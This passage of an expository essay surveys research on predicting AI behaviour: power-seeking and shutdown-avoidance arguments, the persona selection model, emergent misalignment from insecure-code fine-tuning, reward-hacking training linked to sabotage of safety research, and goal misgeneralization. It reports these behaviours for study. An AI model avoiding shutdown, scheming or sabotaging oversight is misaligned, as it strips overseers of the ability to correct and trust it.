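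Bostrom also lists cases in which an agent would change its goals. It might make keeping promises a final goal, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it in a deal. It might have a goal about its goals, such as becoming compassionate. Or it might discard part of a complicated goal if that part is too unlikely to matter to justify the resources needed to store it. The reason for self-preservation also disappears if the agent's goal does not extend into the future, which is the kind of goal Boudry recommends.

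### Foreseeing the win without the moves

Bostrom warns that even if an agent pursues these instrumental goals, its particular actions may be very hard to predict, because a superintelligence could think of plans that would never occur to us. AI researchers associate this limit with Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. The same limit applies to the weak player in Yudkowsky's example, who could expect Kasparov to win without foreseeing his moves. Anyone who could always predict Kasparov's next move could play as well as he does.

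Chess ratings turn the forecast of a win into a calculation. Counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, the standard formula gives a player rated 400 points above her opponent an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−400/400)) = 1 / 1.1 ≈ 0.91

per game. Nobody needs to know anything about either player's style to work this out. But the formula does assume that both of them are trying to win.

If nobody knows an AGI's final goal, a forecaster can't say what would count as success for it. She can hope to predict, at most, that it will seek whatever nearly every goal requires, and that prediction depends on how many goals actually require the things on Bostrom's list.

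### A small example with a shutdown

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) formalized this question in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They cite LeCun and Zador among those who suspect that worries about power-seeking AI come from anthropomorphism, and try to answer that suspicion with proofs about agents in general.

Turner and colleagues model an agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, actions that lead from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects at least as much reward over time as any other. Turner and colleagues say that optimal policies "tend" to take an action if it is optimal for most reward functions, where a reward function is a way of assigning rewards to the states.

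A simple case shows how the reasoning works. An agent stands at a junction. One action shuts it down for good. The other takes it to a hall, from which it can enter any one of three rooms and stay there for ever. The example needs these assumptions:

- The agent knows the layout, every action has its expected result, and the agent always follows an optimal policy.
- Only the state in which the agent ends up matters to it. The junction and the hall add nothing to its score.
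- Shutdown is a state with a reward like any other, which may be high or low.
- The four rewards, for shutdown and the three rooms, are independent draws from a single continuous distribution, so none of the four has an advantage and ties practically never happen.

Each of the four outcomes is then equally likely to have the highest reward, so avoiding shutdown is optimal three times in four. With *n* rooms the figure is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 99% with 99 rooms. The agent gets no reward for survival itself. It usually avoids shutdown simply because it has more places to go if it keeps running.

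Swapping rewards shows the same thing without probabilities. Suppose shutdown has a reward of 9 and the rooms have rewards of 5, 2 and 1, so the agent should shut down. Exchanging the 9 with each room's reward in turn gives three new reward functions, and under each the agent should avoid shutdown. So for every reward function that favours shutdown, there are three that don't. Turner and colleagues base their theorems on symmetries of this kind, so their results hold for most distributions of rewards, not only for independent draws.

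They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by how much reward an agent could get from a state, averaged over many reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down gets 0.5 on average. An agent in the hall can choose the best of three rewards, which averages 0.75, so it has more power by this measure.

The result is sensitive to the assumptions. An agent that cares only about its next step compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for standing in the hall, and if both rewards are drawn from the same distribution, each is higher half the time. The figure also falls to a half if the agent can choose among three kinds of shutdown, for example immediately, after saving its work, or after handing its task to another system, and has independent preferences among them, because there are then three outcomes on each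 side.

The assumption about how rewards arise is even more important. "Three in four" is a proportion of possible goals, and it is the probability for a particular AI only if each of those goals was equally likely. Developers do not choose goals at random, and they may deliberately reward a system for accepting shutdown. Trained systems also don't follow optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) address this by extending the result to "retargetable" decision-making, which roughly means that a change of settings can redirect it towards other outcomes. The extended result covers many agents that are not optimal, but a forecaster still can't use it to work out which settings training will produce.

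### Randomly chosen desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that we know nothing about the desires of a superintelligence, called Sia, and asks what follows. Gallow gives each way the world might turn out a number for how well it would satisfy Sia. These numbers are independent random draws with the same average. Sia can care about how something happens as well as the result. If she loves calculating pi, for example, she may not want to interrupt the calculation to acquire more computers.

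In a single choice between two acts, random desires favour each act equally often, whatever the acts are, even if one is seizing a power station. A tendency can appear, however, when some acts lead to further choices. In Gallow's example, Sia is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. On the first day she compares one prize with the best of all the later ones, so she will usually wait. The junction has the same structure, and if all four outcomes have the same distribution, Gallow's method also gives three in four.

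Gallow denies that this amounts to a tendency towards self-preservation. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she gets the same choice again. Playing can lead to many more sequences of events than the safe option, and random desires may rank any of them first. So if Sia chooses a whole plan in advance, she is much more likely to play than not.

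Gallow's analysis gives more support to goal preservation. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between *a* and *b*, or change her desires in a way that will make her choose *a*. The three possible outcomes are keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If each is equally likely to be the one she now likes best, she will keep her desires two times in three. Gallow also finds that when Sia has three or more acts to choose from, even in a one-off decision, she would lean towards those that leave less to chance. This may make her less likely to improve her own intelligence, since she can't easily foresee what she would do afterwards.

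Two further distinctions in the paper apply to everyone who uses this method. First, something can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help Gallow achieve many things, but getting it would take too much time. Second, an act can be more likely than its alternatives without being likely. A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

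The roulette example is strange because it uses random desires, and hardly anyone would build an AI that valued one particular sequence of trigger pulls above everything else. Companies want systems that cure diseases or run warehouses, which a system can't do once it has been destroyed. For goals like these, the reason for self-preservation is probably much stronger than it is for Gallow's average Sia. But this argument relies on knowing which goals designers choose, so it doesn't support a claim about nearly all possible goals. Gallow ends by calling for empirical work on what desires future AI systems are likely to have, if they have any.

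### What it means to promote a goal

The philosopher Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds a gap in the claim that acquiring resources promotes almost any goal. If promoting a goal means making success more likely, we need to know what the act is being compared with. Comparing it with doing nothing doesn't always work. Sharadin imagines Artie, who has applied for a job and will get it only if he does nothing more about it. Doing nothing promotes Artie's goal, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin concludes that an act promotes a goal only in comparison with some particular alternative.

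A harmless claim about what someone has reason to do can sound alarming if it leaves out the alternative. Whatever Brett wants, he has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison, because the poison would kill him and he could then achieve very little. That is no reason to avoid him, since he will almost never face that choice.

Sharadin applies this to an AI that might acquire extreme amounts of resources. Extreme amounts would help with nearly any goal compared with having none, but an AI will rarely have only those two options. We should worry about whether extreme amounts would help more than moderate ones, and for many goals they wouldn't. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million.

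Bostrom has a partial answer. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could still use more resources to count them again and again. Each check makes success slightly more certain, so an agent that maximises expected utility would never stop if checking had no drawbacks and it had nothing better to do. Sharadin suspects that such reasons are extremely weak, so a small drawback would outweigh them. If so, a forecaster would need to know how the agent weighs drawbacks against tiny gains in certainty, which depends on its design.

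The objection has less force against the prediction of self-preservation. An AI whose operators are about to switch it off may have only two relevant options, to comply or to resist, and for many goals staying on makes success more likely. But the comparison changes if the operators will start another system that finishes the job.

### Do AI systems pursue goals coherently?

All these arguments are about agents that pursue a stable goal competently. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a study from a research fellowship at the AI company Anthropic, tested how far language models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal and how far they fail by being a "hot mess" that pursues no particular goal.

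They gave a model the same task at least 30 times in most of the tests. The results differ from one attempt to the next because a language model chooses its words partly at random, and in some tests they also varied the worked examples in the prompt. They then split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance is what they call error-incoherence. It is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose that the correct answer is 10 and the error is the average squared distance from it:

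| The model's answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 13 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| 7 half the time, 13 half the time | 9 | 0 | 9 | 100% |
| 11 half the time, 15 half the time | 13 | 9 | 4 | 31% |
| 10 in 99 cases, 20 in one | 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99% |

Hägele and colleagues used a related formula for multiple-choice questions, where the model gives a probability to each option. For programming tasks, they recorded which automatic tests the model's code passed on each attempt. They tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models. All came out in 2025, and stronger models have since replaced them. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

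Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Hard questions usually take longer, so difficulty might explain this. To check, Hägele and colleagues compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but clearly more incoherent. But allowing the models more reasoning overall reduced incoherence somewhat, as did combining several answers.

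Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors of every kind. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future AI to sometimes cause something like industrial accidents through unpredictable misbehaviour, and to be less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

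The paper drew quick criticism on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, objected that the technical meaning of "incoherence" is uninteresting and that the paper switches between it and the ordinary meaning. He also argued that the experiments could not have justified conclusions about future AI, whatever their results. A commenter on the post added that variance's share of the error has little to do with whether a system reasons incoherently. The last row of the table supports this. The model there answers correctly 99 times in 100, and most people would call it reliable, but its error-incoherence is 99%.

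Other critics questioned what the experiments measured. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the main experiment, which groups questions by how much reasoning they took, doesn't settle whether the paper's conclusion is true. According to *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, the single measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different causes and remedies.

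Some critics also thought the paper had assumed away deceptive schemers, meaning AI systems that pursue a hidden goal while pretending to cooperate. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author, replied that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would repeatedly cause the same unwanted outcome. That is right if the schemer acts on its goal during the test, but one that behaves well until the test is over makes no errors to classify.

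The experiments support a narrower conclusion about the models tested. When these models failed at difficult tasks, they often failed differently each time, so attributing a fixed wrong goal to them would be a poor way to predict those failures. The measure can't identify a system's goal, because bias can be measured only against a correct answer that the researchers supply. The open-ended safety questions had no such answer, so Hägele and colleagues could measure only how much the replies varied. In one example about disconnection, Sonnet 4 responded differently almost every time.

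## The view that AI trained on human text will behave like people

Allen wanted forecasts to start from actual engineering, and the engineers behind today's leading systems start from human writing. Bostrom's inheritance route instead assumed a person's brain copied in detail and run as software, which nobody has done. Such a copy would never have had to find food or raise a child, but it would have the brain of someone whose ancestors did, so that person's friends could predict the copy much as they predict the person. A language model has no copied brain, but it learns from the writing of people, who do have an evolutionary history. Predicting what people will write next takes some grasp of what they want, fear and find embarrassing.

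An AI trained on human text can speak as if it were human. When asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by Anthropic, explained what "our ancestors" looked for and how "our bodies" treat sugar now, though it has neither ancestors nor a body. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) use this reply, among much other evidence, in *The Persona Selection Model* to argue that people can often predict how an AI assistant will behave by treating it as a human-like character.

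### From many characters to one Assistant

Marks and colleagues, who credit earlier writers with the idea, begin with pretraining. If a story has Linda asking her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, a network has to represent what each of them wants and knows to predict what happens next. Predicting an argument on a web forum also requires some model of the people arguing. So pretraining teaches the network to enact many personas, which are characters with typical traits and aims. They include real people, fictional people and fictional machines.

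*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) explains why learning personas helps with prediction. Someone may write formally at work and casually to friends while keeping the same values, so her persona and situation together predict what she will write.

Developers then give the network a document laid out as a conversation between a user and an "Assistant", and the network continues the Assistant's lines, which already produces a rudimentary assistant. According to the persona selection model, post-training mostly refines this character, using traits the network can already enact. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* warns that such an Assistant would be a patchwork of many speakers and might have values that nobody intended.

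On this view, people who use the finished system are mostly dealing with the Assistant character. Marks and colleagues think that ascribing beliefs and goals to the network may be a mistake, but that ascribing them to the Assistant is as sensible as ascribing them to David and Linda. The network has learned from text in which people's actions mostly fit their goals, and this would justify taking Dennett's intentional stance towards the Assistant without relying on natural selection or a programmer's skill.

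Forecasters can also use the model to predict the effects of training. For each training example, they ask what sort of character would give that reply to that request, and expect the Assistant to become more like that character. For instance, a developer who wants a chatbot to keep its instructions confidential could train it to say either that it can't share them or that it doesn't know them. The second reply is a lie, so Marks and colleagues predict that training on it would make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere. They also expect dangerous behaviour to come from familiar traits such as ambition, paranoia and resentment. An Assistant might also imitate people's wish to stay alive.

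Human text also includes writing about machines, so an AI trained on it may behave like those machines as well as like people. When Marks and colleagues started a passage of reasoning for Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued it with the goal of making paperclips. Someone who knew only human psychology would not have predicted that goal, but it is common in stories about AI takeover. Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged it.

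### What might be behind the character

Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour the character explains. They describe several pictures of the network that produces the character. In one, the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask. It has goals of its own and might take the mask off in a situation very unlike its training. In the opposite picture, the network is like an operating system, or the laws of physics in a simulated world. It runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own, so all the system's goal-directed behaviour comes from the character.

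In a third picture, a simple "router" chooses between personas. If developers reward a chatbot for keeping users engaged, the network might learn to switch personas whenever a user seems bored. The system would then pursue engagement even if none of its personas cared about it. A forecaster could probably guess the router's goal from the training, because such a simple mechanism would have little room to develop other goals.

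There may also be another human-like character between the network and the Assistant. An actor might be playing the Assistant and distorting the part for his own reasons. Or the network might be continuing a story in which a helpful assistant gradually becomes corrupt, even though the Assistant has no plan to. In both cases, someone who understood the Assistant perfectly could still fail to predict the AI's behaviour.

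Marks and colleagues tested whether the Assistant's preferences affect text that the Assistant is not writing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads meant a question about dice, and tails meant planning how to poison a city's water. The network continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across many variants of this test, the pretrained network behind Claude typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

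Either a shoggoth with preferences like the Assistant's or an operating system in which the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters would explain this. Another observation counts against a strong shoggoth view. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation format, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. An agent with its own agenda would have had little reason to do that.

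### Training on insecure code

The best-known evidence for the persona account is a surprising case of generalisation. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, training it further on 6,000 requests for help with Python code and answers to them. The answers contained security flaws that the user had not asked for, and did not warn about them. After this training, the model praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, such as how to make a quick buck, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

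They also ran two controls. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests, so that users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned.

The effect also occurs with training data other than code and in models other than GPT-4o. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four smaller open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They asked each model the same eight questions 30 times and had another model grade the answers. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with less than 1% after training on good advice.

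A calculation shows how a persona account can explain both the effect and the control. Suppose that 2% of programmers are malicious. Malicious programmers put a flaw into half of their answers, and the others do so by accident in 5% of theirs. A reader who sees one flawed answer should raise the probability that its writer is malicious to

(0.02 × 0.5) / (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 17%.

If the user requested the flaw, and every programmer would have supplied it, the answer reveals nothing about the writer. With more answers, each independent of the others, the probabilities are:

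| Flawed answers seen | Malicious, if nobody requested the flaws | Malicious, if the user requested them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 1 | 17% | 2% |
| 2 | 67% | 2% |
| 3 | 95% | 2% |

These figures are invented, and gradient descent does not literally do this calculation. Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that fine-tuning is only inference about a character. But the table shows why identical code could teach a network very different things about the Assistant.

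Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They found a pattern of internal activity, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, that appears when the network processes quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening the pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The team also rewarded bad answers from a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. After this training, mentions of a "bad boy" persona sometimes appeared in that reasoning. A reward is only a number and doesn't describe a character, so Wang and colleagues suggest that the training drew on something the network had already learned.

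### Cheating with permission

In late 2025, Anthropic reported a similar effect from cheating in reward training, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. According to Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short version of Marks and colleagues' essay, training Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. When the researchers explicitly asked for the cheating in the training prompts, the desire for world domination disappeared. Anthropic compares this to the difference between a child who learns to bully and one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

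The method, now called inoculation prompting, fits the right-hand column of the table, since cheating on request is not a sign of bad character. But it fits less well when researchers change the test questions. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, repeated the control in which users want insecure code for teaching. GPT-4.1 trained on these data gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

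Mixing bad examples with good ones can hide the problem in the same way. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversations gave misaligned answers to under 0.4% of the standard questions, but the rate rose to 25% when it was told to format its replies as Python code. Dubiński and colleagues infer that a network can learn "conditional personas", which appear only when something in the prompt resembles the training data. A forecaster then needs to know which cues trigger these personas as well as what the Assistant is usually like.

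One of their results is hard to explain by character alone. They trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with many harmless examples, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without that instruction, most of the resulting models rarely or never identified themselves as Hitler. Telling the models never to adopt unexpected characters often made them identify as Hitler. A sensible actor would not take that instruction as a cue to play him, so the network seems to have responded partly to its wording rather than its meaning.

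Learning to cheat doesn't always make a model broadly misaligned, either. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. A forecaster could not have told which of the two results to expect by asking what sort of person cheats.

### Other explanations

Critics can reasonably object that supporters came up with the persona explanation after seeing the results. In the table, the probability of malice rises only because the figures make accidental flaws rare. Many programmers write insecure code through ignorance or haste, and very few are malicious. If the fine-tuned models had stayed well behaved, supporters could have used the same theory to explain that too. Defenders answer that many of the training examples contain egregious flaws with no apparent purpose, which well-meaning programmers seldom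 write. They also point to a model that was trained to use archaic bird names and then gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the late nineteenth century. Its training data were about birds, and it is hard to think of a character other than a nineteenth-century one who would give both kinds of answer.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests that narrow training may erode the alignment a model acquired earlier, rather than make it adopt a villainous persona. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* gives this some support, because some internal features were weaker in misaligned models and restoring certain ones corrected the behaviour. But erosion can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues found that training on bad advice also caused broad misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and so had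 much less alignment to lose.

The form of the training data also matters more than a simple persona account suggests. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the misaligned features, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the same material did. A defender of this account could plausibly reply that an answer in the Assistant's voice is evidence about the Assistant, while a story about a villain is not. But the experiment does not show whether the question-and-answer form or the machine-written phrasing made the difference.

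Even the length of the answers can mislead researchers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples initially seemed to correct misaligned models almost immediately. Much of this effect depended on the good and bad examples having different lengths. Once the researchers matched the lengths, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

### Forecasting how far a trait will spread

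A theory earns more credit from forecasts than from explanations after the event. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five open models on unsafe advice or excessive flattery in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often the trait appeared in others, such as home repairs. The two rates followed a regular pattern:

Φ⁻¹(rate in the new domain) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the training domain)

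Here Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The researchers estimate the constants α and β from models they have already measured. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, the forecast for a model that gave unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would be unsafe repair advice about 31% of the time. If the model gave unsafe medical advice 84% of the time, the forecast for repair advice would be 54%.

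Mukherjee and colleagues fitted the line to all but one of the models and used it to predict the one left out. On a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the median score was 0.94 for flattery and 0.67 for unsafe advice. In one exception, when the training was on extreme sports and the test on medicine, unsafe advice spread much less in one model than in the other four.

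These forecasts rely on measurements of similar models rather than on imagining a character. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal activity before narrow training could help predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that they could limit the spread of unsafe advice by changing only the last three layers of a network, even when the network had learned the behaviour well in the training domain. A forecaster who thinks only about character would miss this, because the sort of person who gives bad medical advice is the same whichever layers the engineers change.

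### An actor need not be drunk

Critics of this approach argue that imitating a person does not require thinking like one. An actor playing a drunk has to know how drunks walk and talk, but he stays sober and may be thinking about something unrelated while he performs. Similarly, a network that predicts human writing might contain a lot of information about anger or loyalty without having anything that works like either.

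Marks and colleagues can accept most of this. If the actor always plays the part faithfully, an audience that understands the character can predict what the actor will do on stage, whatever his private plans. They also give a reason to doubt that training creates an unfaithful actor. Pretraining has already taught the network to enact agents with many kinds of goals, and adapting one of them is a simpler way to fit the post-training data than building a new agent from scratch. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones into very different limbs.

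Some studies of network internals fit this reply. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that internal directions for traits such as evil appear early in pretraining and stay stable, and *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that pretrained networks already encode emotion as well as post-trained ones do. Evidence that post-training reuses these structures makes a wholly separate actor less likely but can't rule one out. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that reused structures may be over-represented among those researchers can interpret. The objection matters most to a regulator worried about rare situations, because a faithful actor and an unfaithful one may behave the same way in every ordinary test.

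### Adding 36 and 59

A 2025 study by Anthropic found a case in which a model produced a human-like answer through an unfamiliar process. Researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One pathway in the network estimated the approximate size of the sum, while another computed only the last digit, from 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

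The persona selection model can explain the description, since a person who had just added two numbers might well give it, but it doesn't predict the method. Marks and colleagues deal with other oddities, such as assistants claiming 9.11 is greater than 9.9, by separating what the character is trying to do from what the network can do. An author who believes water boils at 50°C will write scientists who make the same mistake, but readers can still understand what those scientists want.

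On this reply, we can still forecast the Assistant's aims, but the human analogy is much less useful for predicting its errors. A teacher can guess which sums a pupil will get wrong because she knows the pupil's method. Someone who believed Claude's description of carrying the 1 would look for mistakes in the wrong places. On harder tasks too, an assistant with helpful intentions could fail in ways that no helpful person would.

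### Heavier reward training

The persona selection model depends on pretraining being the main source of an AI's behaviour. Reward training can produce skilled agents without any human examples, as it did when networks that started from random weights learned to play chess and Go better than any person. If developers used much more reward training, a language model might acquire goals that belong to no character in its pretraining text. Training might also change the Assistant gradually, for example by rewarding a looser and looser idea of honesty, until people could no longer predict much of its behaviour from its human traits.

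Marks and colleagues take this possibility seriously. They reply mainly that post-training still consists mostly of conversations in which a helpful, knowledgeable person could plausibly say what developers want the AI to say, so adapting a persona remains the easy solution. They expect this argument to weaken if developers train AI for work with no human equivalent, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor data. They add that developers greatly increased post-training during 2025, and their impression, which they did not measure, is that the persona selection model did not become less useful. The evidence on whether post-training teaches anything fundamentally new is mixed. In one study language models struggled to learn unfamiliar codes, while in another small models seemed to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch.

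### Characters that can be copied

Even an AI that imitated a person perfectly would be in a very different situation from a person's. A person has one body and one continuous life, so it is clear what "I" refers to. When an AI assistant uses the word, it could mean, for example, the weights, the character, a single conversation, or all the copies running at that moment. Human habits of thought are no guide to which is right. An assistant that began with a human idea of itself might therefore abandon it after thinking about its circumstances, and its later behaviour could depend on which idea replaced it.

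Copying also changes what it is sensible to do. Suppose a customer tries to trick a human clerk into revealing a password. The clerk can say that she is suspicious, and she will remember the attempt tomorrow. A chatbot's user can often rewind the conversation to before the refusal and use the chatbot's explanation of why it refused to try a different approach, which the chatbot will meet with no memory of the first. A chatbot with exactly the clerk's goals may therefore do better to refuse without explaining, and a forecaster who asked what the clerk would do could get the wrong answer.

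Marks and colleagues recognise that human and fictional characters are poor models for some of the traits an AI needs, such as coordinating with many copies of itself or being comfortable without lasting memories. They propose writing new role models and adding them to the training text. They see Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes the character the company wants, as partly an attempt to do this. They cite a study by Tice and colleagues in which adding descriptions of well-behaved AI to the pretraining data made the resulting assistant behave better, and adding descriptions of malign AI made it behave worse. If role models can determine an AI's identity in this way, predicting its behaviour will require knowing what its developers added to the training text, because human nature offers no precedent for a character that exists in many copies at once.

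## The view that AI is trained rather than designed

Marks and colleagues hope that developers can write better role models and train an AI to take after them. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that anyone can know beforehand what such training will produce. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI, they argue that engineers understand the procedure that sets a network's weights but not the resulting network. If they are right, a choice between predicting an AI from its design and predicting it from its evolution leaves out today's systems, because they did not evolve and nobody designed their inner workings.

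### Grown, not crafted

Yudkowsky and Soares describe such systems as "grown, not crafted", which is also the title of the book's second chapter. The code that AI engineers write is ordinary and readable, but it only adjusts the weights. *Why does gradient descent matter?*, a page on the book's companion website, traces a common quarrel to this distinction. Some engineers who hear that nobody understands what goes on inside an AI take it to mean that nobody understands how to train one, and they are indignant because they have spent years learning to do it.

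Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, accepts this description. He repeats his co-founder Chris Olah's remark that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", and compares the process to growing a plant or a colony of bacteria, in which people set the conditions for growth but can't predict the exact structure that emerges.

*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, on the same website, contrasts this with Deep Blue. Its builders could have explained every number in the program and predicted with some confidence how changing one would change its play. They had also written the formula that scored each position. No engineer can find a formula like that in a language model, so a forecaster has to infer the model's goals from its training or behaviour.

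### Contraception, nuts and sugar

Natural selection favours traits that spread the genes behind them, yet it produced people who use contraception. Yudkowsky points out in an early essay on the website Read the Sequences that the brain makes sex pleasurable whether or not it is likely to produce a child. People want sex, and for most of human history that was enough to produce children.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page on the book's website, uses squirrels to explain why selection took this route. Mutation could produce a simple compulsion to hoard nuts much more easily than it could produce a squirrel that stores nuts because it wants descendants and understands how winter, food and mating affect its chances of having them. That kind of reasoning takes a sophisticated brain, and squirrels had to survive winters long before they could have had one. Beavers, similarly, start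 plugging holes when they hear running water. When researchers made leaks that were visible but silent, the beavers ignored them.

The human taste for sugar has a similar origin. Sweet foods tended to be nutritious in our ancestors' environment, so a liking for them led our ancestors to eat well. Now that people can manufacture sweets, the same liking makes them ill. In each of these cases, the creature pursues something that correlated with what selection favoured. The correlation fails when the creature becomes clever enough to create new options or when its environment changes.

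Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from gradient descent, which strengthens whatever improves the score most easily, whether or not the programmers intended it. Training data also tend to fit more than one goal. The replies that help people are mostly the same ones that people say helped them, so a network trained on people's ratings could learn to aim at helping people or at getting them to say they were helped.

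In a paraphrase by the economist Robin Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, the argument is that knowing a mind came from evolution or training is little help in predicting what it will want outside the conditions that formed it. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that a superintelligent AI would want something its developers did not intend, but they don't claim to know what. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique of their book, objects that they offer an analogy instead of evidence, and no theory that data could refute. That is a reasonable objection to their forecast for superintelligence, which nobody can test yet. Their claim about correlates is easier to test, because researchers can train a small system in an environment where the target and a correlate always coincide, and then separate the two.

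### The agent that ran past the coin

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) is the source of the usual vocabulary for such failures. It calls a system an optimiser if it searches among possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimiser, since it searches among possible weights for ones that do well on the training objective. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, even though its makers optimised it for keeping water in. A trained network might be like the bottle cap, or it might have become an optimiser with its own learned objective. Nothing guarantees that the learned objective will match the training objective, just as human desires don't match the gene copying that evolution selected for.

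Developers can therefore fail in two ways. They may choose a training objective that doesn't express what they want, which Hubinger and colleagues call a failure of outer alignment. Or the network may learn a different objective that happened to score equally well in training, which is a failure of inner alignment. A careful reader of the training code might spot an outer failure before training starts, but not an inner one, because the objective the network learns isn't in the code.

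Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave a simple example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps through automatically generated levels full of obstacles and monsters. They rewarded the agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they later put the coin in random places, the agent still got past the obstacles as well as before, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level.

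Someone who knew the reward and knew that the agent was skilful would have predicted that it would fetch the coin. If they had also looked at the training levels, they could have seen that reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end always earned the same reward. The network with two weights had the same ambiguity, because its inputs were always both 1 in training. One more training example, with inputs of 1 and 0 and a target of 1, would have removed the ambiguity, since only weights of 1 and 0 fit both examples. Similarly, Langosco and colleagues found that the CoinRun agent missed the coin far less often when they put it in a random place in even a small share of the training levels.

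So the problem was easy to fix once somebody had noticed the ambiguity. But CoinRun has few features to confuse, while the text that language models learn from contains more correlations than anyone could list. The experiment also doesn't show that the agent had a learned objective in Hubinger and colleagues' strict sense. It may have searched for a route to the end of the level, or it may just have had a habit of moving right. The difference would matter to a forecaster if the route ahead were blocked, because an agent with only the habit would keep pushing against the wall, while one with an objective would look for a way round.

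### Does human history tell us anything about AI?

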